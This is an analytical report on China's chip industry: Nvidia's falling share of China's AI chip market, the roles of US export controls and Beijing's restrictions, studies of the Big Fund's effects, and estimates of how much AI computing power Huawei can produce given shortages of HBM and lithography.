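| Company | Share in 2025 | Share in the first half of 2026 |
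|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | 2% | 3% |
| AMD and others | 10% | 19% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 processors in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. These numbers imply a total market of about 2 million, the same as the half-year average for 2025. If IDC counted the same products in both reports, Chinese companies mostly replaced Nvidia's sales and added little to the number of chips sold. The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power because IDC counts a small processor for answering queries the same as a large one for training.

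T-Head and Kunlunxin depend less on state pressure than the others because their owners, Alibaba and Baidu, can use the chips in their own data centres, much as Google does with its in-house processors. The parent company has to deal with early faults, but it also gets the improved chip. Huawei sells to companies that compete with its own cloud business, so it has more to gain from rules that limit which other chips those companies can buy.

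Other estimates of Nvidia's position range from dominance to no market share. Tom's Hardware gives figures from the brokerage Bernstein, TrendForce and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (*Huawei braces for $12 billion*). Huang also told AP that the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia's share | Chinese companies' share |
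|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2024 | 66% | Not given |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | At least 47% |
| Huang | Spring 2026 | Zero | Not given |
| TrendForce (forecast, high-end chips) | 2026 | Not given | About half |
| Bernstein (forecast) | Coming years | 8% | Not given |
| Morgan Stanley (forecast) | 2030 | Not given | 86% |

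Huang's zero and IDC's 34% are the hardest figures to reconcile, since both refer to 2026. Huang was probably talking about new sales of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, because the company told investors it was not counting on any data-centre revenue from China. IDC's count may include less powerful cards, stock that distributors already held, or chips that resellers brought in without Nvidia's involvement. IDC did not say which products make up the 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). American rules bar both chips from China, so any that arrived were probably smuggled. Huang also wants Washington to loosen its controls, which gives him a reason to stress Nvidia's losses.

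Nvidia's remaining share also matters more than its size suggests. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds that Chinese companies hold more than half of the market but that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. Chinese chips have a larger share of the work of answering users, the task for which Huawei designed its main 2026 chip.

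### Washington's rules or Beijing's?

The American and Chinese governments have both reduced Nvidia's sales in China, but at different times. Nvidia's share had already fallen to about two thirds by 2024, before Beijing's main measures against it. American controls explain much of that fall, although Chinese state bodies already favoured domestic suppliers. The size of the fall is uncertain because Huang's 95% and Bernstein's 66% may not measure the same market. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, months before Chinese officials told companies not to buy it.

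Beijing's measures did not stop Nvidia's sales in China immediately. IDC's figures imply that the company shipped about 1.2 million processors there in the first half of 2025, 1 million in the second half, and 0.7 million in the first half of 2026. Beijing issued most of its guidance in the second half of 2025. Washington and Beijing were both restricting sales for most of this period, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the decline. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) names both American controls and Beijing's import approvals as causes.

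By the second half of 2026, Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, and Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If each buyer could order 100,000 chips, the licences covered up to a million. ByteDance and Tencent are known to have received about 20,000 of them.

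If Beijing had let the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong into the mainland in the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share would have been roughly 49% to 64%, instead of 34%. The lower figure assumes that all of them were additional purchases, and the higher that each replaced a Chinese chip. These figures probably overstate Beijing's effect in that half-year, because many of the American licences came late in it. They are a better guide to what would happen if Beijing opened the market now.

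American rules still matter more than Beijing's for the best chips. They bar Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese developers would presumably prefer to the older H200, so Beijing has not had to decide whether to block it. They also make Beijing's own restrictions easier to defend, because companies lose less by giup the H200 than they would by giving up Nvidia's best chips, and they have already had reason to prepare to use Chinese ones.

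Some of the new demand for Chinese chips is voluntary. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's processors, and Alibaba and Tencent offered the model on their clouds within hours. Orders for the Ascend 950PR, the version of Huawei's chip used to answer users' queries, then grew so fast that its price reportedly rose about 20%. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of these chips in 2026, which Tom's Hardware expects to fall short of demand. As long as demand exceeds supply, stricter purchasing rules would do little to raise Huawei's sales, because it can already sell every chip that SMIC makes for it.

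## Has the spending built a stronger chip industry?

China's chip industry is much larger and more capable than it was in 2014, but Chinese companies still supply only about a third of the country's chips. State money clearly paid for new factories. Its effect on companies' performance is harder to measure because the state often backed companies that were already doing well, and American export controls gave them new customers.

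### Output against the targets

China met several goals from the 2014 guidelines. Its chip industry had sales of about 885 billion yuan in 2020, slightly above the 870 billion that the guidelines implied. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, a little ahead of schedule. The toolmaker AMEC met the goal of selling to foreign factories. *国家产业投资基金与企业创新* (Zhang and Zheng, 2021) reports that its machines were etching 5 nm chips for TSMC by 2020.

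The self-sufficiency targets went much worse, whichever way analysts count.

| What the rate covers | Year | Rate | Roadmap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factories in China | 2020 | 15.9% | 49%, later raised to 58% |
| Chinese-owned factories only | 2020 | 5.9% | None |
| Supply from Chinese companies | 2024 | 33% | 59–67%, on a straight line from 2020 to 2030 |
| Wafers at 7 nm and below | 2025 | 8% | None |

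The first two rates come from IC Insights. TrendForce (2026) cites the newspaper Nikkei for the third, and Financial News (2026) cites Goldman Sachs for the fourth. None is close to the 70% that many people expected chips to reach by 2025.

The jump from 5.9% to 33% mostly reflects different methods. IC Insights counts chips by where they are made, so it leaves out a processor that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes. Nikkei's figure probably includes such chips. It excludes foreign companies, whereas the 33% in the roadmap for 2016 included their Chinese plants, so Chinese-owned firms have made some progress even though the two figures are the same. If Nikkei's measure is comparable with the estimate of below 20% for Chinese-owned firms in 2013, their share has risen by a little over one percentage point a year. Reaching the 80% that industry leaders propose for 2030 would require a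 rise of almost eight points a year.

The same leaders also proposed two goals that are easier to check: stable production at 14 nm, and a trial 7 nm line that uses only Chinese equipment.

The result looks better when measured by the number of chips produced. China made 484 billion in 2025, more than four times the 109 billion it made in 2015, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). These totals count a cheap timer and an AI processor as one chip each. China's bill for imported integrated circuits, one of the original reasons for the policy, rose from about $231 billion in 2013 to $386 billion in 2024, according to Chinese customs data, though it fell from roughly 2.4% of GDP to 2.1%.

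### Older chips, memory and software

China's clearest success is in older chipmaking processes. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity in the first half of 2026, raised prices and made money, largely by selling to Chinese customers. Hsiao thinks these results provide little evidence about China's abilities in lithography, advanced measuring equipment or the newest processes. SMIC, the world's third-largest foundry, had about 5% of world foundry revenue in 2025, compared with about 70% for TSMC.

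Goldman Sachs expects Chinese supply of chips at 7 nm and below to cover two thirds of demand by 2035, or 410,000 of the 619,000 wafers needed each month. Supply would have to grow by 46% a year for ten years, a 44-fold increase. SMIC could not expand that much with its current lithography scanners, so the forecast depends on Chinese-made scanners or continued imports.

China has made more progress in memory chips than in advanced logic. In 2025, Samsung reportedly licensed patents for bonding flash memory wafers from YMTC, a company founded in 2016. DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that CXMT's DDR5, the current standard memory for computers and servers, came within 1% of SK Hynix's in a benchmark. YMTC and CXMT still use many foreign machines. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC wants Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of its tools but depends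 on foreign tools for its most advanced flash.

Apart from lithography, China has made the least progress in design software. Synopsys, Cadence and the German company Siemens held more than 70% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to Xinhua. The United States stopped their sales to China in May of that year and allowed them again in July as part of a trade deal. The ban was too short to show whether Chinese designers could manage without their software.

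### Equipment, from polishing to lithography

Chinese chip factories now buy far more Chinese-made equipment. The usual figure for the domestic share in 2025 is 35%, up ten percentage points in a year. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) attributes that figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Tom's Hardware reports that the share was about 10% three years earlier and that the government had aimed for 30%.

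The 35% is probably a share of machines rather than of spending. The research firm JW Insights found that Chinese tools made up 35% of those installed but only about 23% of spending on new equipment (이, 2026, *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). If both figures describe the same purchases, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

Chinese companies' market shares also vary widely by type of tool, which the averages don't show. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, by Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives these companies' shares of the world market. The table compares those figures with shares of the Chinese market from Yole Group, a French research firm, and the Chinese industry association. The third column assumes that China buys 40% of the world's tools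 of each type and that Chinese toolmakers sell only at home.

| Type of tool | Share of world market, 2025 | Implied share in China | Yole's share in China | Association's share in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | 32% | Over 30% | Not given |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | 26% | Over 30% | Over 40% (etching) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 25% | Over 30% | Over 40% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.5% | Below the other types | 18% |

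The first three rows roughly agree, but the lithography figures do not. For 0.2% of the world market to equal 18% of Chinese spending, China would have to make only about 1% of world purchases, which is far below any plausible estimate. The association may have counted machines rather than spending, including many cheap machines for packaging and older chips. The figure near zero is more useful for a factory that needs an advanced scanner.

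China is gaining in most other fabrication tools. Between 2019 and 2024, according to CSET, its world share rose by eight percentage points in dry etching and by eight in polishing, where the gain came mainly from one company, Hwatsing. In 2025 the largest gain was 2.8 points in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Chinese companies had lost share in these machines over the previous five years, and Yole estimates that they still have only about 12% of the Chinese market for them, with a similar share in measuring and inspection tools. In packaging and testing equipment, Chinese companies lost world share in every major category in 2025.

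CSIS notes that lithography has been an official priority since the 2006 science plan. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that the best scanner SMEE makes regularly is a 90 nm-class machine, and that the immersion model it announced in 2023 never reached a factory. In December 2025 SMEE won a government order worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a scanner with 110 nm resolution.

The Big Fund's first phase can directly explain little of the rise in the Chinese share of equipment. *国家产业投资基金与企业价值* (Luo, Song and Xie, 2023) traces about 105 billion yuan of its investments, of which 48% went to manufacturing and 1.2% to toolmakers. Most of the rise came after the American controls of October 2022, and 이 attributes chipmakers' faster switch to Chinese tools to those controls and a worldwide tool shortage. But without earlier state support for companies such as AMEC and Naura, chipmakers would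 have had fewer Chinese tools to switch to. The factories the fund paid for were also among the toolmakers' main customers.

Higher sales have not made China's chip toolmakers much more profitable. Nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 14–49% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). The two largest profit increases came mainly from items unrelated to equipment sales.

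### Did the money cause the improvement?

Most studies of the fund use a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in supported companies − change in other companies.

Suppose companies that receive support go from 100 to 150 patents a year, while others go from 100 to 120. The method gives an estimated effect of 30 patents a year. But if the supported companies were better from the start and would have reached 140 anyway, the true effect is 10. This selection problem is serious for a fund whose managers look for promising companies.

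Zhang and Mayer studied deals from 1991 to 2010 and found that Chinese government venture capital firms picked companies that were already likely to reach the stock market (cited in Kajitani, Chen and Mitsunami, 2022, *How Do Industrial Guidance Funds Affect the Performance of Chinese Enterprises?*). After allowing for this, they estimated that state-backed companies were 26 percentage points less likely to reach the stock market than privately backed ones.

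Zhang and Zheng avoid the problem by treating the whole chip industry as supported. They compared 122 listed chip companies with 1,121 others in related industries from 2009 to 2019. After 2014, the chip companies' research spending rose by 13.8% relative to the others, or about 15 million yuan per company a year. That comes to about 11 billion yuan across all 122 companies over six years, equal to about 8% of the fund's first phase. Comparing the increase with the fund's size is a little unfair, because the fund mostly paid for factories and put much of its money into unlisted companies.

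The 13.8% also includes the effects of everything else that happened to chip companies after 2014. Zhang and Zheng found no relative change in the companies' tax rates or grants, which makes those explanations less likely, but rising demand and investor enthusiasm remain possible. They also calculated their margins of error from only about six broad industries, which usually makes results look more certain than they are.

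Zhang and Zheng's patent results are weaker than they first appear. They conclude that the fund encouraged real inventions without a flood of poor applications, because the rise in patents granted was statistically significant and the rise in applications was not. But they estimate that grants rose by about 11% and applications by 12%. The rise in applications was not significant only because the estimate was less precise.

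Luo and colleagues instead compared recipients of the fund's money with other listed chip companies, 165 in all, from 2014 to 2021. They measured Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. After the fund invested, a recipient's Q rose by 0.72 relative to the others, whose average was about 2.7. With more closely matched companies, the gain was 0.44.

The year-by-year estimates, however, suggest that the fund bought into companies that were already rising. Recipients were catching up with other companies in the years before the fund invested, and they show no statistically clear gain in the three years afterwards. A higher share price may also reflect hopes of further state support rather than better chips.

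Two other Chinese studies used similar methods and found benefits. Tong, Li and Tian (2024), in *"弯道超车"*, found that the fund raised total factor productivity, the output a company gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *国家产业投资基金的创新激励效应研究*, which covers listed chip companies from 2009 to 2021, reports more substantive innovation among recipients. The studies differ on which companies benefit most. Tong and colleagues found the largest effect in small, poorly governed companies, while Zhang and Zheng found higher research spending mainly in large, established ones.

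Kajitani and colleagues handle selection better, but their study covers all guidance funds and all manufacturing. They matched 126 recipients with 126 companies of similar size, age, debt, profitability and industry. Within a year of the investment, recipients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, had grown by about 50% relative to the others, and their workforces by about 20%. Productivity and the share of sales spent on research did not change significantly.

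This is good evidence that the funds pay for expansion, but it does not prove that they fail to raise productivity. The sample is so small that the productivity result is consistent with anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of almost a fifth. Kajitani and colleagues also followed companies for only two years, and a new chip factory often needs longer to reach full production. Matching cannot remove differences that do not appear in company accounts, such as better engineers.

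Research on Chinese industrial policy more broadly is also discouraging. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, compared listed companies that the plan targeted with those it didn't. The targeted companies got more subsidies for innovation, though not necessarily more in total. They spent more of their revenue on research but showed few clear gains in patents or productivity, according to a brief by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy.

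*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examines direct subsidies to listed companies from 2007 to 2018. The money tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity then grew more slowly than that of others. Grants for research and new equipment did no better. Some recipients may already have been in decline, which could make the subsidies look less effective than they were. The findings also apply more to grants than to a fund that buys shares and expects to sell them.

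Buying shares in companies may well work better than subsidizing them. In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, Cheng, Xu and Yang study a reform of the national budget law that put the most pressure on cities with heavy subsidies. Those cities switched from subsidies to government venture capital. Fewer companies then started up, but they were better and more innovative, and private investors also put in more money. Because the law did not single out individual companies, the comparison largely avoids the bias that arises when officials choose likely winners. However, it compares state shareholdings with subsidies, not with no support at all.

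Most of these studies also leave out the fund's largest investments. Phase I had 81 projects but invested directly in only 23 listed companies, according to Luo and colleagues. Those 23 did not include YMTC or the subsidiaries that run SMIC's factories. Hardly any private investor would have paid for a new Chinese flash memory company on YMTC's scale in 2016, so the case for a large effect is strongest for companies like YMTC, which have no similar company to be compared with.

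A common argument for subsidies is that a factory's costs fall as it gains experience, so early support can make it competitive later. Using a model of the world's foundries, Goldberg and colleagues estimate that this effect, known as learning by doing, exists but is smaller than people commonly believe. They also estimate that much of the learning spreads across borders, as foundries learn from foreign customers, partners and equipment suppliers. A subsidy in one country can therefore help others, but companies and governments can also block this learning. Export controls limit what SMIC can learn from foreign firms, so it has to learn more from its own production, where the gains seem to be modest.

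### Failed projects and corruption

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC. It started in 2017 with plans to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. Its founders had no track record in chipmaking, but they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, and bought an advanced ASML scanner. The private investors supplied little of the money they had promised. By 2020 HSMC had pledged the unused scanner as collateral for a bank loan, and in 2021 it dismissed its staff without having sold a chip.

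HSMC lost much less than the 128 billion yuan it planned to spend. Zhang and Zheng describe that sum as subsidies, but it was the planned budget, and officials had recorded only about 15 billion yuan of investment by the end of 2019. Most of the public money came from a district of Wuhan and none came from the Big Fund, so HSMC is better evidence against local governments' choices than against the fund's. It was one of several such cases. The Wall Street Journal counted at least six large chip projects that failed in about three years after receiving at least $2.3 billion, mostly from governments.

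The Big Fund was directly involved in Tsinghua Unigroup, a partly state-owned group that borrowed heavily to buy chip companies. Unigroup had liabilities of about 200 billion yuan when it defaulted in 2020. A court began restructuring it in 2021, and investors took it over for 60 billion yuan in 2022. The old shareholders lost their stakes, but the group's main businesses survived. UNISOC still sells phone chips, and YMTC, which Unigroup had set up with the Big Fund and Hubei province, became China's leading maker of flash memory.

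In July 2022 the authorities detained Lu Jun, a former president of the fund's management company, according to Kajitani and colleagues. Two weeks later they announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, the fund's head. Investigators also detained Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman, that summer. In May 2025 a court convicted Zhao of taking about 470 million yuan of state assets, among other crimes, and gave him a suspended death sentence, which in China usually becomes life imprisonment.

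Theft on that scale is small compared with the fund's 138.7 billion yuan. The fund would lose far more if its managers backed the wrong companies, whether for bribes or because they knew too little. The magazine Caixin Zhoukan, cited by Kajitani and colleagues, reported that many of the fund's staff came from China Development Bank, did not necessarily know the chip industry, and had weak incentives to invest well.

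The scandals changed how the state invests more than how much it invests. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* cites fraud and corruption, along with American sanctions, as reasons for closer state supervision in Phase III. China Policy, a research firm in Beijing, argues that the desire for self-reliance outweighed some of the remaining governance problems. Less than two years after the arrests, the government launched Phase III, which was larger than the first two phases combined.

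### Is China building too many older chips?

An industry has overcapacity when its factories can make more than customers will buy at prices that cover costs. Chip factories tend to keep producing anyway. Suppose a wafer costs $1,000 to make, of which $600 is depreciation on machines the company has already bought. If the price falls to $700, the factory loses $300 on each wafer, but it would lose $600 by standing idle, so it keeps running and the low price spreads to its competitors abroad. A private owner would eventually stop replacing the machines, but a state investor who accepts low returns may keep paying for them.

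China's foundries showed little sign of overcapacity in 2026. SMIC used only 68% of its capacity in early 2023 but almost 96% by the third quarter of 2025, and Hsiao's report of full factories and rising prices suggests that demand has caught up with capacity. Some of that demand comes from Chinese customers who worry about losing foreign suppliers, or whom the government has pressed to buy at home. That demand may last longer than an ordinary boom, but it also means that Chinese factories could be taking business from foreign ones even when prices are high.

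Other parts of the industry already have a glut. In December 2024 DIGITIMES reported that a Chinese maker of silicon carbide, a material for chips that control high voltages, had filed for bankruptcy while many competitors kept expanding. The foundries are also adding capacity, including Hua Hong's third factory in Wuxi, and the next fall in demand will show whether they have built too much. Without waiting for that, the US government found China's policies on older chips unfair in December 2025 and scheduled a new tariff for June 2027.

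### Can many failures still meet a security goal?

One defence of the spending is that a fund can succeed even if some of its investments fail. Bork's *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* calls the Big Fund a scattergun strategy with mixed results, and Lim's *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (2024) counts SMIC and YMTC among the successes. The fund's financial results support this defence so far, since the first phase had doubled its net assets by the end of 2024 despite the failures.

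Security is a stricter test. A venture capital fund can live off one great success, but a country that wants to make chips alone needs at least one working supplier at every step. If it backs n companies at each of s steps, and each company has a chance p of success, the chance of a complete supply chain is

(1 − (1 − p)^n)^s.

If a supply chain has eight steps and each company has a 30% chance of success, backing three companies at every step produces a complete chain only about 3.5% of the time. Backing eight at every step raises this to 62%. Duplication that looks wasteful to an economist can therefore make sense for security. These figures are only illustrative, and they hold only if companies fail independently. In practice, several Chinese scanner projects could fail because they all lack the same lens.

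Extra money therefore helps most at the weakest step. Another credible attempt at a lithography scanner could add a lot to China's security, unlike a sixth company in silicon carbide, which adds almost nothing. China seems to have learned this late. Toolmakers received about 1% of the Phase I money that Luo and colleagues traced. Huawei's network of suppliers now includes about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography, according to an essay in American Affairs.

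Even an incomplete supply chain helps against partial restrictions, but there is no agreed estimate of how likely those are compared with a complete cut-off.

The defence is weakest where failed projects use up resources that money cannot quickly replace. HSMC tied up experienced engineers and a scanner that SMIC could have used. RAND, an American research organisation, credits China's system with impressive gains in technology and manufacturing scale, but warns that official mandates spread the costs among companies and institutions in ways that are hard to measure. For example, a chipmaker that has to buy a worse tool gets lower yields, a loss that does not appear in the fund's accounts.

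## How much AI computing power do Chinese chips provide?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which on paper have as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei will add a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, which would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's. The gap with the whole foreign industry is wider, because Nvidia uses only about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and much of the rest goes into AI chips from companies such as Google and AMD.

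### From chips to computing power

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each one is weaker, so the two gaps multiply.

| | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million |
| Nvidia's lead | 3.9 times | 6.6 times | 26 times |

Nvidia's main chip, the B300, has a similar lead over Huawei's, the Ascend 950. The B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's output.

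The 1.5 million figure comes from adding up the memory Huawei can get, because every chip needs memory and the company is short of it.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
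| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Another 34% use foreign HBM and provide 43% of the computing power. The other half are 950PRs, which process prompts and use a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

The 2026 total may be too high. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in autumn 2026 that only small numbers of the 950PR had reached the market, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Huawei was still testing its 950DT systems and expected to deliver them in volume around the end of the year. If all the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, the 2026 total would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's. If half of the 950PRs were delayed too, it would be about 530,000, or 2.3%. Epoch AI also counts chips when Huawei makes them, so the total could include some that are still waiting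 for servers. However, IDC counted 572,000 Huawei processors in the first half of 2026, which is evidence against a lower total, although some of those may be older or smaller models.

Chips also perform below their rated speed in practice. The 910C's rated speed is almost 80% of an H100's, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performs about 60% as well, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Using the lower figure would cut Huawei's 2026 total by about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips also perform below their rated speed, but they probably lose less because Nvidia's software is more mature.

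### Why memory is the tightest limit

Huawei has had more logic dies than it could use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but that Huawei would finish only 805,000 chips that year, including those with dies from TSMC, because it lacked HBM for the rest. The report estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

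Until 2026, Huawei relied mainly on a stockpile of foreign HBM. The American government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, and China's total reached about 13 million. The table uses Epoch AI's assumptions about what happened to those stacks.

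| Step | HBM, in millions of gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes | 208 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 166 |
| Used by the end of 2025 for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs | 122 |
| Left for 2026 | 45 |

A 910C holds 128 gigabytes of HBM, but one package in five fails, so each finished chip uses up 160 gigabytes. The remaining stock is enough for 280,000 chips. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in the estimate. The 150,000 figure is much less certain, because Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue. By August 2026 the 910C had sold out in China (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

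Money could buy this stockpile while the sales were legal, but it cannot easily buy another one. Future growth therefore depends mostly on CXMT. Epoch AI uses forecasts from SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Patel and colleagues' work, for the number of wafers CXMT will devote to HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month | Share of CXMT's memory wafers | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
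| 2025 | 5,000 | Not given | Not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also want HBM for their chips. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip. Allowing for these factors reduces the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what the year-end figure implies.

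State money can pay for new HBM lines and compensate CXMT for making less ordinary memory. Over 90% of the company's wafers still go to other products, so it could switch many of them to HBM. But converting an ordinary memory line to HBM requires extra tools, and money does not directly improve yield, the share of output that works. Raising yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would almost triple CXMT's HBM supply without using more wafers. Its engineers have to learn how to do that in production, but patient state investors can cover the cost of low-yield production while they learn.

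### Logic dies without EUV

SMIC seems to have enough capacity for now. At the defect rate SemiAnalysis estimates for SMIC, a wafer yields about 100 working dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. Each Ascend 950 needs two dies, so the 1.07 million in Epoch AI's estimate would require about 2.7 million dies if one package in five fails. SMIC could make those in a year from roughly 2,200 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Ascend 950 would need less than 5% of that capacity.

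Others think SMIC's capacity is much smaller. Goldman Sachs forecasts 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, after 44-fold growth, which implies that China supplied only about 9,300 a month in 2025. The Ascend 950 would need almost a quarter of that, and phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same supply. According to Huxiu, Huawei executive Yu Chengdong told reporters in September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not keep up with demand. His statement fits the lower figure better, though capacity can also be tight at 60,000 wafers if Huawei's phones take most of them. If logic dies run short, Epoch AI's forecasts for later years are too high.

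TSMC's dies met much of the early demand. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them through other companies, in breach of export controls, and Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by mid-2026. SMIC can match that number. It has also kept buying chipmaking tools, because Japan and the Netherlands often copy American tool controls about six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to place large orders. Huawei and its affiliates were the world's fourth-largest buyer of these tools in 2024, spending $7.3 billion to equip their own factories.

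No Chinese company can buy an EUV machine at any price, and this limits the power of each chip more than the number of chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should fit about 137 million transistors into a square millimetre, only 20% more than N+3. Nvidia plans to move to TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process in 2028 and to stack two layers of logic, which would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC could increase density further by using extra exposures on its older scanners, and state investors could accept the higher costs, but its process would still be well behind TSMC's.

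### Packaging

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, which would give the Ascend 970, due in 2028, four times the performance of the Ascend 950. SMIC's N+4 process fits only 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain has to come from using more silicon in each chip. If performance rises in line with the number of transistors, the 970 needs about 3.3 times as much logic silicon as the 950, or seven dies of 400 mm² instead of two. Making the same number of chips would then take 3.3 times as many SMIC wafers, and each failed package would waste more working parts.

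State money is more useful in packaging than in lithography, because China already has a strong packaging industry and can import most of the machines. Besi, a Dutch maker of tools that bond dies together, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. But Nvidia is also using larger packages. TSMC plans to expand its largest package from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

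A rough way to compare the limits is to remove one at a time from the 2026 estimate.

| Change | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 4% |
| No packaging failures | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Twice the transistor density, as at TSMC | 1.8 million | 8% |
| Unlimited HBM | About 4 million | 17% |

The last row uses Patel and colleagues' figure of 5 million 910Cs, and the other rows assume that nothing else becomes scarce. HBM would thus have helped Huawei more in 2026 than an EUV machine. Patel and colleagues note that the Chinese government seemed to agree, because in the 2025 trade talks it asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

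### The forecast for 2028

For later years, Epoch AI asks how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's lead is then

lead = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

| | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Nvidia's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

In 2028 Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would grow roughly eightfold in two years, but its total output would barely exceed the 880,000 of 2026 because the new HBM would mostly replace the foreign stockpile.

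Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows because its next chips add a lot of computing power and relatively little memory, while Huawei's do the reverse. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It will have three times the memory of the smaller version of the 950DT but only about twice the computing power. The HBM in 240,000 of those 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs, which would have a third less computing power in total. Huawei presumably accepts this because generating answers with large models takes a lot of fast memory.

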